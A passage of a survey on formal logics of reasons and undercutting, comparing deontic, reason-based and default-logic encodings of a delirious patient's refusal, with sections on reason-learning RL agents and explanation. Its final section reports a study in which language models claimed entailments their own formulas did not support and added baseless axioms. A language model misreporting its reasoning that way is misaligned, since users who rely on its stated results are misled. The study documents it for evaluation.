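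*LOGicalThought* (2025) describes a system in which a language model writes labelled rules and declares which override which. For example, the rule about penguins overrides the rule about birds. Adding an exception requires a new rule and a new declaration, but no change to the old rule. The new rule may still state the wrong exception. If the rule about delirium concluded that one ought to treat, it would have the same fault as O(T/I). To express the undercut, it should conclude only that the refusal is not a reason.

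## Reason-Based Logic and default logic, which treat reasons as both rules and objects

Two older systems can express such an undercut directly. Jaap Hage and Bart Verheij developed Reason-Based Logic for legal arguments, and John Horty adapted default logic to reasons for action. Both systems combine the two encodings. The link between a fact and what it supports is a rule that the logic uses to draw conclusions, like a conditional norm, but the rule also has a name, so we can make statements about it, as we can when reasons are arguments of a predicate.

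### The rules of Reason-Based Logic

Reason-Based Logic extends first-order logic. It represents a rule as a term with three parts:

rule(id, condition, conclusion)

The id is a unique name. Since a rule is a term and not a sentence, it is neither true nor false, but it can be valid. The condition and conclusion also have to be terms, so Hage and Verheij name a sentence by making its first letter lower-case. Refuses(p) is the sentence that patient p refuses the treatment, and refuses(p) is its name. The rules of inference connect each sentence to its name, so we no longer need premises such as Obtains(r) ↔ R.

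For the feverish patient, we can start with two facts and two rules, where Saves(p) means that the treatment would save p's life:

- Saves(p)
- Refuses(p)
- Valid(rule(wellbeing, saves(x), ought(treated(x))))
- Valid(rule(autonomy, refuses(x), ¬ought(treated(x))))

Five more predicates describe what happens to rules and reasons. *Excluded* means something prevents a rule from being applicable. *Applicable* means the facts satisfy a rule's condition and nothing excludes the rule. *Applies* means the rule produces a reason. *Reason* relates facts to a conclusion and has a third argument, "pro" or "con". *Outweighs* compares two sets of reasons that bear on the same conclusion.

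Hage and Verheij give five rules of inference and two axiom schemes, which amount to the following:

- **R1.** Whatever follows in first-order logic also follows here.
- **R2.** If a rule is valid, we can derive its condition, and we *cannot* derive that it is excluded, then it is applicable.
- **R3.** If a rule is applicable, the facts that satisfy its condition are a reason to apply it.
- **R4.** If a rule applies, those facts are a reason for its conclusion or, if the conclusion is negated, a reason against the sentence without the negation.
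- **R5.** If all the derivable reasons for a sentence together outweigh all the derivable reasons against it, the sentence follows. If the reasons against it outweigh the reasons for it, its negation follows.
- **A6.** Any non-empty set of reasons outweighs the empty set.
- **A7.** An applicable rule is not excluded.

### The patient in three versions

Without any information about weights, we can derive that the life-saving benefit is a reason to treat:

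1. The wellbeing rule is applicable, by R2.
2. The benefit is a reason to apply the rule, by R3.
3. The rule applies, by A6 and R5, because there is no reason against applying it.
4. Reason(saves(p), ought(treated(p)), pro), by R4.

The same steps for the autonomy rule give Reason(refuses(p), ought(treated(p)), con). The derivation then stops, because R5 requires a premise stating which reason outweighs the other. We can derive neither Ought(treated(p)) nor its negation, and the conflict doesn't affect whether somebody ought to repaint the ward. The two rules don't contradict each other, because applying a rule yields only a reason for its conclusion.

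Now suppose the patient is competent and a competent refusal outweighs the benefit. We add

Outweighs({refuses(x)}, {saves(x)}, ought(treated(x)))

and R5 gives ¬Ought(treated(p)). We can still derive that the benefit is a reason to treat.

Finally, suppose the doctor discovers the delirium. We keep all the premises, including the one about weights, and add Incompetent(p) and a third rule:

Valid(rule(delirium, incompetent(x), excluded(rule(autonomy))))

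This rule applies in the same way as the others, and gives Excluded(rule(autonomy)). We can then no longer use R2 to show that the autonomy rule is applicable, so the refusal is not a reason against treating. The benefit is the only reason left. By A6 it outweighs the empty set of reasons against treating, so Ought(treated(p)) follows. The old premise about weights does not block this conclusion, because R5 compares only the reasons we can still derive.

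We reversed the verdict without deleting or editing a premise, which was impossible in the four monotonic logics. Like the answer-set program, R2 lets us presume competence, so we didn't have to write it into the rule as a hidden condition.

The result depends on how the autonomy rule is encoded. If the rule concluded ought(¬treated(x)) instead of ¬ought(treated(x)), the refusal would be a reason for "one ought not to treat" but not a reason against "one ought to treat". Each sentence would then have one reason for it and none against, so both would follow by A6 and R5. Hage and Verheij solve a similar problem, in which two rules each prevail over the other, by adding a scheme that makes one rule's prevailing a reason against the other's prevailing. We could add a similar scheme for obligations.

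A more awkward problem is that Excluded applies to a whole rule. If p is delirious and another patient, q, competently refuses, Excluded(rule(autonomy)) also stops q's refusal from counting as a reason. To avoid this, we would need a separately named rule for each patient.

We would also need a separate rule for the document that p signed while competent, because if the autonomy rule covered both refusals, the delirium would cancel both. If we add a rule about written refusals, the fact that p signed one, and a premise that this refusal outweighs the benefit, we can derive ¬Ought(treated(p)), again without changing any earlier premise.

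### Reasons about rules and weights

An applicable rule may still not be applied, because there can be stronger reasons against applying it. Hage and Verheij borrow an example from Lon Fuller, in which a rule forbids sleeping in a railway station to keep tramps from spending the night there. An old lady dozes off while waiting for a late train. Her sleeping makes the rule applicable, which is a reason to apply it, but applying it to her would defeat its purpose, which is a reason not to. If the second reason outweighs the first, the rule does not apply, and her sleeping is no reason to call her conduct forbidden. No such weighing takes place when a rule is excluded.

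A rule can also apply when its condition is not satisfied. Dutch law once provided that a tenancy continued when the owner sold the house, and courts extended this to other transfers of the house. Similarly, we might apply the autonomy rule to a competent patient who can't speak but pushes the syringe away. If we can derive that the rule applies on the basis of this gesture, R4 makes the gesture a reason against treating.

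Because a comparison of weights is an ordinary sentence, there can be reasons for it too. Hage and Verheij describe a real case in which a small supermarket had to dismiss either Mary or Richard. Mary's longer service was a reason to dismiss Richard, but his better qualifications were a reason not to. The judge found that Mary was still suitable for the job, so Richard's better qualifications mattered little. Mary's suitability was a reason why her seniority outweighed his qualifications, though it was not itself a reason to dismiss Richard. In the same way, a mild fever could be a reason why the life-saving benefit outweighs a refusal without itself being a reason to treat.

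We can also argue about which of two rules prevails. Suppose a constitution permits the exercise of religion, but a town's traffic rule forbids processions on weekdays. The constitution's higher rank is a reason for it to prevail, and the traffic rule's greater specificity is a reason for that rule to prevail. If we add that rank outweighs specificity, we can derive that the traffic rule is excluded and a religious procession on a weekday is permitted. Parent's framework builds the priority of specific norms into the logic, whereas here another reason can outweigh specificity.

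R5 compares sets of reasons, so it can handle Max's inconvenient wedding. We can add one premise that the inconvenience outweighs seeing either aunt alone, and another that seeing both aunts outweighs the inconvenience. But we need a separate premise for each combination that matters. If the sting of the needle becomes a reason against treating the delirious patient, A6 no longer applies, and we can't conclude anything about treatment until we add the premise that saving a life outweighs the sting.

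### Checking a set of conclusions

R2 and R5 are unusual because they depend on what we cannot derive. We can use R2 only if we know that we cannot derive that the rule is excluded, and R5 only if we have found every reason on both sides. We therefore can't build the set of conclusions one step at a time.

Hage and Verheij instead start with a complete set of sentences, E. To test it, they apply all the rules to the premises, but read "we cannot derive that the rule is excluded" as "E does not contain the sentence that the rule is excluded", and "all the derivable reasons" as "all the reasons in E". If the result is E, then E is an *extension*. A sentence is derivable if it belongs to every extension. Each of our three versions of the patient's case has a single extension.

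Some theories have two extensions. Suppose each of two hospital policies tells staff to disregard the other. In one extension, the first policy applies and excludes the second. In the other, the second applies and excludes the first. Neither exclusion belongs to both extensions, so we can derive neither.

A theory containing a policy that tells staff to disregard that very policy has no extension. If a candidate extension E does not contain the sentence that the policy is excluded, the policy applies and we can derive that sentence, so the result differs from E. If E does contain the sentence, the policy does not apply and we cannot derive the sentence, so the result again differs from E. Since there are no extensions, every sentence trivially belongs to all of them, and we can derive anything. Hage and Verheij admit that this is counterintuitive, especially since two policies that exclude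 each other do not have this effect. They leave it to whoever writes the premises to avoid such paradoxes.

### Defaults with priorities

Horty's logic has fewer special predicates. A default W → T lets us conclude T from W unless something prevents it. The arrow is a rule of inference, not the ordinary "if … then". A theory consists of a set H of facts, a set of defaults, and an ordering of those defaults, where δ < δ′ means δ′ is stronger than δ. Some pairs of defaults may be unranked.

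We have to decide which defaults to rely on. A *scenario* is any set of defaults we might select, and we evaluate each default relative to a scenario S:

- It is *triggered* if its premise follows from H together with the conclusions of the defaults in S.
- It is *conflicted* if the negation of its conclusion follows from them.
- It is *defeated* if a stronger triggered default has a conclusion that contradicts its own.
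- It is *binding* if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

A scenario is *stable* if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding relative to it. A *proper* scenario is a stable one in which the defaults do not support themselves, so the default A → A cannot establish A on its own. An *extension* consists of the facts, the conclusions of a proper scenario, and whatever follows from them.

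In *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, Horty identifies reasons with the premises of triggered defaults. For the patient, let δ₁ be W → T and δ₂ be R → ¬T. If W and R are the only facts and neither default is stronger, there are two proper scenarios, because selecting either default makes the other conflicted. Selecting δ₁ gives an extension containing T, and selecting δ₂ gives one containing ¬T.

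For the competent patient, we add δ₁ < δ₂. Since δ₂ is triggered and stronger, it defeats δ₁. The only proper scenario is {δ₂}, which gives ¬T. W is still the premise of a triggered default, so the benefit remains a reason to treat, though a defeated one.

To represent the delirium, we add the fact I and a default δ₃, I → Out(δ₂), where Out(δ₂) means that δ₂ is excluded. Horty changes the definition of "triggered" so that an excluded default can't be triggered. The only proper scenario is now {δ₁, δ₃}. There δ₂ is not triggered, so it can't defeat δ₁, and we get T even though δ₁ < δ₂ is still a premise.

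An excluding default can itself be excluded. If the patient refused during a lucid interval, we can add this fact and a default that concludes Out(δ₃). The refusal then counts again, and we get ¬T. Horty has a similar example in which one drug makes everything look red and another is its antidote.

In these examples, each default is about a particular case, so Out(δ₂) cancels only this patient's feverish refusal. The document the patient signed earlier can have its own default, E → ¬T. If we rank this default above δ₁, we get ¬T, and again we have only added premises.

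### Is an excluded reason a reason with no weight?

Several philosophers, including Jonathan Dancy and Mark Schroeder, have treated undercutting as an extreme case of weakening, in which the reason's weight falls to nothing. Horty once had a formal theory of this kind, which excluded a default if its priority fell below a threshold. But such a theory implies that if a default is excluded, every weaker default is too.

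Horty tests this consequence with two examples that have the same form. In the first, a mathematician claims to have proved a conjecture, and a more reliable mathematician claims to have disproved it. A third, even more reliable, says the second is too unreliable to trust. We should then ignore the first as well. In the second example, a captain orders soldiers to do something, a major orders them not to, and a colonel tells them to ignore the major. Here the captain's order stands, although the captain ranks below the major.

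The patient's case resembles the one about the officers. We assumed that the refusal was stronger than the benefit, so if excluding the refusal also excluded everything weaker, it would exclude the benefit and leave no reason to treat. A defender of the threshold theory could reply that the delirium lowers the refusal's rank until it is no longer above the benefit's. But then we would have to withdraw δ₁ < δ₂, which we can keep if we use Horty's predicate. When we do want the exclusion of a reason to exclude weaker ones too, as with the mathematicians, Horty adds that as a premise.

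A further difficulty is that a weak default can exclude a stronger one. Suppose a visitor has heard a rumour that the patient is confused, and we add a very weak default from the rumour to Out(δ₂). The rumour then cancels the refusal completely. Horty tentatively suggests protecting a default by adding to its conclusion that it is not excluded, so that δ₂ becomes R → ¬T ∧ ¬Out(δ₂). By the definitions above, this doesn't quite work, because one proper scenario contains the protected refusal but another still contains the rumour and the benefit. We therefore get two extensions instead of a verdict.

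Priorities can also be conclusions of defaults. A hospital committee might rank the benefit above the refusal while national law ranks it below, and a further default could rank the law above the committee. Horty tests whether a scenario is proper by using the ranking that results from it.

### Two definitions of "ought"

When a theory has more than one extension, Horty offers two ways to derive obligations:

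- On the *conflict account*, A is obligatory if A belongs to *some* extension.
- On the *disjunctive account*, A is obligatory if A belongs to *every* extension.

If neither of the patient's reasons is stronger, the conflict account, like Nair's simplified version of it, gives both OT and O¬T but not O(T ∧ ¬T). The disjunctive account gives neither OT nor O¬T. It gets its name from cases such as the promises to the identical twins. In one extension, you dine with the first twin, and in the other, you dine with the second, so on this account you ought to dine with one or the other.

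In a review of Horty's *Reasons as Defaults*, Thomason (2012) says Horty shows convincingly that arguments against conflicting final obligations fail and that both accounts are viable. Logic alone therefore cannot settle the choice between them, which depends on whether we believe in such conflicts.

In the disjunctive account, different reasons can support the same conclusion in different extensions. Horty doubts that we should always accept such conclusions. Suppose each of your parents has half a million dollars, and you should put down a large deposit on a yacht only if you will inherit at least one of these sums. Your brother says your mother is leaving you her money but your father is not. Your sister says the opposite. Each extension contains the conclusion that you will inherit half a million, but since your brother and sister contradict each other, perhaps neither is right. Two doctors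 who recommend the same drug from incompatible diagnoses would raise a similar worry. Horty leaves open how to tell when we should accept the shared conclusion.

Some default theories have no proper scenario, and therefore no extension. For example, suppose we can conclude A by default, but a stronger default leads from A to ¬A. If we rely on the first default, we trigger the second, which defeats it. If we don't, nothing triggers the second, and the first is binding again. Horty thinks we can safely accept such theories if we use the every-extension definition. Taken literally, however, that definition makes everything obligatory when there are no extensions, while the conflict account makes nothing obligatory.

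### When facts become obligations

Critics object that Horty's approach can't account for conditional obligations. The facts in H belong to every extension, so on either account, if the patient refuses and is delirious, the patient ought to refuse and ought to be delirious. To evaluate a conditional obligation O(B/A), we add A to the facts and check whether B belongs to the resulting extensions. This makes O(R/R) trivially true, as it was in DDLE.

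Violated obligations cause a more serious problem. Suppose the patient needed the treatment, never refused it, and died without getting it. Since ¬T is now a fact, the default W → T is conflicted and can't be used to derive T. The only extension contains ¬T, so we conclude that the patient ought not to have been treated. Similarly, in Chisholm's puzzle, the fact that Jones does not go to help implies that Jones ought not to go.

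To restore the obligation to treat, we can put KD's operator O into the conclusions of the defaults and write W → OT and R → O¬T. Since OT is consistent with ¬T, the obligation still holds when it is violated. Merely refusing to count facts as obligations would not restore it. Axiom D makes OT and O¬T inconsistent with each other, so Out and the definitions of conflicted and defeated defaults work as before. For Jones, the defaults ⊤ → OG, G → OM and ¬G → O¬M, together with the fact ¬G, give OG and O¬M without conflict.

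I think this answers the objection, but it gives up part of Horty's original idea. Horty explained obligation as what belongs to an extension, using only ordinary sentences and defaults. After the repair, each default already contains an obligation, much as a conditional norm does.

Constrained input/output logic separates facts from obligations, so a refusal does not become obligatory just because it happens. In its simplest version, Chisholm's norms imply that Jones ought to go and ought not to tell the neighbours. If the norms conflict, we can accept only what follows under every way of restoring consistency, as in the version Parent uses, or whatever follows under at least one. These two options parallel Horty's two accounts. But in its usual form the logic has no names for norms, so a norm's conclusion cannot be that another norm is excluded.

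### Agents that learn defaults from criticism

In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) propose using Horty's logic to restrict what an artificial agent may do. They start from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In their example, the agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge as quickly as possible. If it does not wait for people to cross, it might push them off the bridge, and people in the water will drown unless it rescues them.

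The agent has defaults that lead from facts about its surroundings to types of action, for example "if someone is on the bridge, wait" and "if someone is drowning, rescue them". At each step, the agent works out which obligations it can't fulfil together, adds this to the facts, and finds all the proper scenarios. If there are several, it picks one at random. A filter, which Baum and colleagues call a moral shield, then removes every action that doesn't fit the obligations in this scenario, and the agent chooses among the rest.

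Baum and colleagues say they adopt the disjunctive account, but they swap the definitions of the two accounts, using "each" extension for the conflict account and "any" for the disjunctive one. The agent's behaviour is still compatible with Horty's disjunctive account, because it does one or the other if nobody has told it whether to wait or rescue first.

The agent learns its defaults from a *moral judge*, who may be a human or a program. When the agent does something wrong, the judge reports what it should have done and why. For example, if the agent waits while someone drowns, the judge reports that it should have rescued them because someone was drowning. The agent adds the corresponding default if it does not already have it, and ranks that default above every default in the scenario it had chosen.

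This method can teach the agent that one reason outweighs another, but not that a fact undercuts a reason. Suppose the agent wrongly respected our patient's delirious refusal. The judge would report that it should have treated the patient because the treatment would save their life. The agent would then rank the benefit above refusals in general, and treat the next competent patient who refused. If the judge corrected this too, each default would rank above the other, which a strict ordering forbids. The designers could prevent this by making "competent refusal" a single fact in the agent's vocabulary, but that would put the exception back into the rule. Horty's predicate Out would be a better solution, since the judge could then report what excluded the refusal.

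Dargasz built a first working version, described in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025). It uses a filter to stop the agent from pushing people off the bridge and a separately trained component to carry out rescues. In initial experiments, the agent learned its reasons from a rule-based judge and acted on the obligations it derived. Dargasz also compared it with an agent that receives a separate reward for moral behaviour.

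The priorities matter a great deal here. Dargasz suggests that an agent that has learned to rank rescue higher, and so pushes one person off the bridge to save another from drowning, is arguably reasoning soundly. Many people would reject that ranking, but they couldn't use the logic to show that it is wrong. Dargasz also discusses the objection that the framework neglects consequences and their probabilities, which seems especially pressing in this case because the person pushed may drown.

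*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) describes a later architecture based on the same logic. The architecture keeps a general theory of reasons and derives a smaller model from it for each situation, using what the system currently observes.

### What someone still has to supply

Proofs are harder to find and check in both logics. In Reason-Based Logic, unlike in KD, checking one step can mean checking all the premises, because a step that uses R2 is correct only if nothing in the theory leads to the rule's exclusion. Hage and Verheij are dissatisfied with their definition of extensions because it gives no method for constructing one. Baum and colleagues' algorithm finds the proper scenarios by testing every set of defaults. Ten defaults give 1,024 sets, which is manageable, but thirty give more than a billion.

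We can't derive from either logic that saving a life outweighs a delirious patient's refusal, or that delirium excludes the refusal. In the dissertation *Rules, Reasons, Arguments* (1996), Verheij holds that logic does not determine which rules are valid or which reasons exist, and that we have to find out by studying how the members of a community argue. This method is plausible for law, where a rule's validity depends on what legislators and courts have done, but less so for ethics, since a whole community could be wrong about whether a patient's refusal counts.

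Researchers have also tried to estimate the weights. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) cites work by Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit that does this with metaheuristics, a family of general-purpose search methods. But any such method needs verdicts or some other standard to fit the weights to.

Thomason raises the related question of where defaults come from. When a default gives the wrong result, the case may be an exception to a good default or evidence that the default was bad. Thomason doubts that anyone has a good account of the difference. Baum and colleagues' agent can't draw this distinction, because it adds and ranks defaults but never deletes one.

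## Whether the proof gives the right reason

A valid proof can still give the wrong reason why someone ought to act. Isabelle checks that the verdict follows from the premises, but it does not check the proof's *fidelity*, which is whether each fact has the same role in the proof as in the moral explanation. A faithful proof for the feverish patient would derive the verdict from the benefit and use the delirium only to set the refusal aside. The only proof that succeeded for this patient, in DDL_CJ, does not work this way.

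### How the delirium became a reason to treat

Farjami and colleagues report a repair for DDL_CJ. Its English wording compares two reasons, but its formula, O(T/I), contains neither. Factual detachment still yields OₐT from this formula if the incompetence is settled and treatment is open.

W plays no part in this derivation. We can delete O(T/W) and the premise that W is fixed, and OₐT still follows. It follows even if we add that the treatment would *not* save the patient's life.

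The formula also covers patients it should not. Suppose it is possible to give the treatment to an incompetent patient whom it cannot help. Then T is true at some world in the context I ∧ ¬W, so condition 5(e) gives O(T/I ∧ ¬W). The same reasoning gives O(T/I ∧ ¬R) for incompetent patients who have not refused anything, although there is no refusal for incompetence to cancel. Incompetence therefore counts as a reason to treat, rather than only as an undercutter of refusal.

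If the model had used O(T/W ∧ I), the verdict would at least have depended on the benefit. But if the condition states the reason, the incompetence would still be half of that reason.

Some exceptions do belong in such a norm. In an example from *A logic for default deontic reasoning*, you ought not to kill the dog Fido, but if Fido is attacking a child, you ought to. The attack is both an exception to the rule and a reason to kill the dog, so the more specific norm states the right reason. Delirium is an exception to the rule about refusals but not a reason to treat, and O(T/I) cannot express this difference.

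### Five checks

A reader can look for such mistakes without knowing how the prover works:

1. Delete the supposed reason and see whether the verdict remains.
2. Try to prove the opposite verdict from the same premises.
3. Ask whether each fact keeps its role as reason, undercutter or enabler.
4. Ask whether the defeated reason is still visible.
5. Ask "why this rather than that?"

*Deontic Explanations in Åqvist's Systems*, by Ciabattoni, Istenič Urh and Parent, proposes a definition of explanation that includes a version of the deletion check. Premises minimally explain an obligation if they entail it and no weaker selection from the same premises does. Suppose Austrian law requires drivers to use their lights in bad weather, to use them in darkness, and to pay a toll on federal highways. Together, the three norms entail that drivers ought to use their lights in bad weather or darkness,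 but the toll norm is irrelevant, so the explanation leaves it out. By the same standard, the benefit is not part of the explanation that begins with O(T/I).

Failing the deletion check is not conclusive, because a verdict can have two sufficient reasons. If the treatment would also stop an infection from spreading to other patients, we might delete W and still conclude that one ought to treat. Ciabattoni and colleagues therefore call the disjunction of all the minimal explanations the complete explanation. After the deletion, we have to check whether what still supports the verdict is a reason to treat. The risk to other patients is such a reason, but the delirium is not.

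We can check a fact's role by keeping that fact and removing the others. A reason to treat should count in favour of treatment by itself. An undercutter should not, since it has nothing left to undercut, and neither should an enabler such as competence. We should also distinguish explaining an overall verdict from explaining why something counts for or against an act. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* reports wide agreement that these differ. A proof that starts from O(T/W) may explain why one ought to treat, but we need the principle about wellbeing to explain why the benefit is a reason to treat.

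The defeated reason should stay visible because, like the sting of the needle, it may matter later. If delirium cancels the refusal, a colleague who finds the patient lucid an hour later needs to know that the patient refused and why the refusal did not count.

The question "why this rather than that?" makes explicit what other why-questions leave unstated. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes Denis Hilton's remark that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". To explain why a vehicle took one road, for example, we can work out what would have happened on another. Two comparisons are useful for our patient:

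- Why treat this patient rather than respect the refusal, as we would if the patient were competent? Because of the delirium.
- Why treat this patient rather than a delirious patient whom the treatment cannot help? Because of the benefit.

On its own, O(T/I) fits the answer to the first question, which may be why it looks plausible. But it doesn't answer the second question, because it requires treatment for both patients.

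A fact can make the difference between two cases without being a reason. Ciabattoni and colleagues define when one fact, and not another, explains why someone is permitted rather than forbidden to do something. In their example, vehicles longer than 12 metres may not drive unless the excess is due to aerodynamic devices and is at most 500 millimetres. The devices explain why a lorry longer than 12 metres may drive, but they are hardly a reason to drive it.

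### Both verdicts without a contradiction

The DDL_CJ premises still include O(¬T/R), so if the refusal is fixed, they yield Oₐ¬T as well as OₐT. The consistency check can miss this conflict, as it can others in DDL_CJ, because the negation of OₐT is ¬OₐT, not Oₐ¬T.

System E, the logic of DDLE, has the same weakness, and Ciabattoni and colleagues show how it can distort an explanation. Their example comes from European data protection law and has the structure of Chisholm's puzzle. A company ought to process personal data lawfully. If it processes them unlawfully, it ought to erase them. If it processes them lawfully, it ought to keep them, because of an agreement with the customer. It has processed some data unlawfully.

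Suppose we take it as settled that the company processed the data unlawfully. It then ought to erase the data, by the norm about unlawful processing, and ought to keep them, by deontic detachment from the other two norms. In the stronger systems F and G, this is a contradiction. In E it is consistent, but every unconditional obligation follows. The obligation to erase the data follows from just two premises, that the company ought to process the data lawfully and that it is settled that it did not. This verdict is correct, but the proof never uses the norm that requires erasure.

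We should therefore also try to prove the opposite verdict and something unrelated, such as an obligation to repaint the ward. Someone who believes in moral dilemmas may accept both verdicts about a patient, but nobody should accept the obligation to repaint. If the prover finds no proof, one may still exist. Isabelle's model finder, Nitpick, can sometimes rule this out by finding a model in which the premises are true and the unwanted obligation is false.

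### The encodings compared

The table applies the checks to the premises we used for the feverish patient. For KD, these are (B ∧ U) → OT, B and U. There are two rows for DDL_CJ, because a more careful author could have put the exceptions into the conditions:

- O(¬T/R ∧ ¬I): a competent refusal makes withholding treatment obligatory.
- O(T/W ∧ ¬(R ∧ ¬I)): the benefit makes treatment obligatory unless there is a competent refusal.

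| Encoding | Does the verdict depend on the benefit? | Do the premises avoid the opposite verdict? | Do the facts keep their roles? | Is the defeated reason visible? | Do both comparisons come out right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicates with a bridge axiom | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes, if the premises also cover competent patients |
| KD with constants | no, only on B | yes | no | no | no |
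| DDL_CJ with O(T/I) | no | no | no | yes, but as if undefeated | no |
| DDL_CJ with exceptions in the conditions | yes | yes | no | partly | yes |
| Reason-Based Logic | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Default logic | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In KD, B and U are joined by "and", so they have the same role in the formula. We can tell that one stands for a reason and the other for an undercut only from their English translations.

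The rewritten DDL_CJ norms give the right verdicts, so the worst failures come from O(T/I), not the logic. But the norms' conditions still mix reasons with enablers. And when a competent refusal prevails, the norm about the benefit does not apply, so nothing records that there was a reason to treat.

Predicates are good at identifying the right reason, even though the inference rests on an added axiom. Farjami and colleagues object that the predicate encoding weakens the connection between reasons and obligations, but it can still state clearly what role each fact plays. We can write that the benefit is a reason for treating and that the patient's incompetence keeps the refusal from being a reason against it. Mistakes are also easier to notice. If a model wrote Reason(i, t), a reader would see at once that it makes incompetence a reason to treat, whereas O(T/I) can be mistaken for a harmless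 statement about incompetent patients.

Reason-Based Logic and default logic have the same advantage and don't need a completeness premise. But they don't guarantee that the proof gives the right reason, because someone could still write the default I → T, which would repeat the mistake.

### Explanations as sets of norms and facts

Several researchers have tried to define what counts as an explanation of a normative conclusion. Their definitions cover some of the five checks but differ in how they treat undercutting.

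*Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (Yu and Lu, 2024) describes LeSAC, a system that helps designers of self-driving cars justify their decisions. LeSAC builds arguments from legal norms, each of which rests on a principle, and ranks the principles to decide which arguments prevail. An explanation lists the norms in an argument for the conclusion and in an argument that defends it, the principles behind the last norm in each argument, and any priorities among those principles.

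In one example, a car encounters a dog. Braking hard would endanger the passenger, and swerving would mean hitting either a tree or a street lamp. The car ought to hit the tree. The explanation includes the norm against hurting the dog and the priority of citizens' safety over animals' lives, so we can see what was at stake on each side. But it doesn't include the reason for hitting the tree rather than the lamp, because the manufacturer's preference determines that choice and the definition leaves out such preferences. Yu and Lu regard the choice as within the manufacturer's discretion.

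LeSAC deliberately excludes undercutting. Yu and Lu argue that anyone who claims that a norm does not apply must give reasons, and they replace the undercut with a norm that has the opposite conclusion and rests on a higher principle. In our case, the opposite of "it is obligatory not to treat" is "it is permitted to treat". This is better than O(T/I), since a permission is not a reason to treat. But the priority belongs to the principle. If the patient also signed a refusal while competent, and that refusal rests on autonomy too, the norm about delirium defeats both refusals, whereas an undercut would cancel only the feverish one.

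Ciabattoni and colleagues also let permissions cancel obligations, but only when the permission has a more specific condition. We can adapt this by writing the undercut as P(T/R ∧ I), which means that treating is permitted if the patient refuses while incompetent. In system E, given suitable premises about what is possible, this permission cancels the obligation that came from the refusal. The obligation to treat still comes from the benefit alone. The permission doesn't cancel the obligation from an earlier signed refusal, because "refuses while incompetent" is not a more specific version of "signed a refusal". That obligation then conflicts with the obligation to treat, and the framework leaves the conflict unresolved because it has no priorities among norms.

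Their notation also includes O\*_W T, which means that T is obligatory because of W. This requires that O(T/W) holds, that W is true but could have been false, and that T could be either true or false given W. If a proof ended in O\*_I T, its mistake would be visible in the last line.

### Explanations that survive new facts

In court, the other side may raise further facts. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, in *Stable Normative Explanations*, therefore look for facts that support a legal conclusion whatever consistent facts are added later. Di Florio, Governatori and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Normative Explanations*, give the example of a law that forbids lending without a licence. Having a licence explains why someone may lend, but this explanation is unstable because an insolvent lender is banned even with a licence. Insolvency is a stable explanation of why someone may not lend.

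Stability is useful in a dispute, but it can favour the wrong reason. Suppose we have three rules:

- If the treatment would save the patient, treat.
- If the patient refuses, don't treat. This rule beats the first.
- If the patient is incompetent, treat. This rule beats the second.

The incompetence alone is a stable explanation of the verdict, even though it is the unfaithful one, because no further fact can defeat the third rule. The benefit alone is not stable, because we might learn of a refusal.

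Defeasible Logic, on which both papers build, can fix this problem with *defeaters*, rules that can block an opposing rule but cannot establish a conclusion. If we turn the rule about incompetence into a defeater, the incompetence no longer supports treatment by itself. Together with the benefit, it gives a stable explanation in which both facts have the right roles. However, Di Florio and colleagues leave defeaters out of their argumentation framework, so this remedy is not available there.

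Stability is also hard to check. Computing what follows from a given set of facts takes polynomial time, but deciding whether an explanation is stable is co-NP-complete, which makes it as hard as deciding whether a propositional formula is a tautology. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for either problem. Governatori and colleagues conclude that a program that questions users to establish their legal status would need heuristics.

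### Explanation as a dialogue

The fifth check is the starting point for van Berkel and Straßer, in *Towards Deontic Explanations Through Dialogue*. One party states an obligation and the other asks, "Why, despite this apparent obligation to the contrary?" The dialogue succeeds if it meets four conditions:

- There is an argument for the stated obligation, with an answer to every objection.
- There is an argument for the contrary obligation, and the two arguments are incompatible.
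- A further argument defeats the contrary one, again with an answer to every objection.
- The answers are compatible with each other.

Each argument either derives an obligation from facts and norms or concludes that a norm is inapplicable. This structure looks right for our patient, because the delirium should make the norm about refusals inapplicable without itself being a reason for treatment.

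But in van Berkel and Straßer's system, a norm becomes inapplicable only by conflicting with other norms or with a constraint. The norms "if there is a benefit, treat" and "if there is a refusal, don't treat" make each other inapplicable. On the more permissive of their two standards, the dialogue can then succeed for either verdict, and the delirium plays no part. If we restrict the second norm to competent refusals, nobody can construct an argument for withholding treatment. The dialogue is then only "semi-successful", because the question presupposes a conflict that does not exist.

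Neither result quite captures that there would have been a reason against treating if the patient had been competent. Van Berkel and Straßer list several open challenges: richer conflicts, priorities among norms, and the case-based reasoning common in bioethics.

### Unstated assumptions in contracts

All these definitions assume that somebody has already written the norms correctly. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) studied how well language models write them. They used statements about real non-disclosure agreements, each labelled by whether a passage from the agreement entails it, contradicts it or does neither.

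Wang and colleagues first relabelled 400 examples by strict logical standards. They moved 89 examples from "entailed" or "contradicted" to "neutral", and only 18 the other way. For example, one clause says that the recipient may use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. To conclude that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, one must assume that the agreement states that purpose. Two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether a statement needed such an assumption.

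Five models then translated the passages and statements into first-order logic. Each model also had to give a label as though it had run the solver Z3 on its translation, and the researchers ran Z3 on the same translations for comparison. All five models' own labels were right more often than Z3's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 83.0% of the time, compared with 74.5% for Z3 on its translations, and Qwen2.5-72B was right 69.1% of the time, compared with 48.3%.

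The models often reported that a passage entailed or contradicted a statement when Z3 found that it did neither, which Wang and colleagues call *scope laundering*. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen, though Qwen's rate was 28.6% without the invalid translations. The higher scores therefore do not mean that the models reasoned from the formulas.

Farjami and colleagues avoid this problem because they run Isabelle on the formulas. But Wang and colleagues found that models also add axioms with no basis in the text, which running the solver cannot fix. One clause required each party to return all materials on request. The translation added permissions, further duties to return things, and clauses about which duties outlast the agreement. The prompt had asked for unstated assumptions, but the models could not reliably tell which ones the contract needed.

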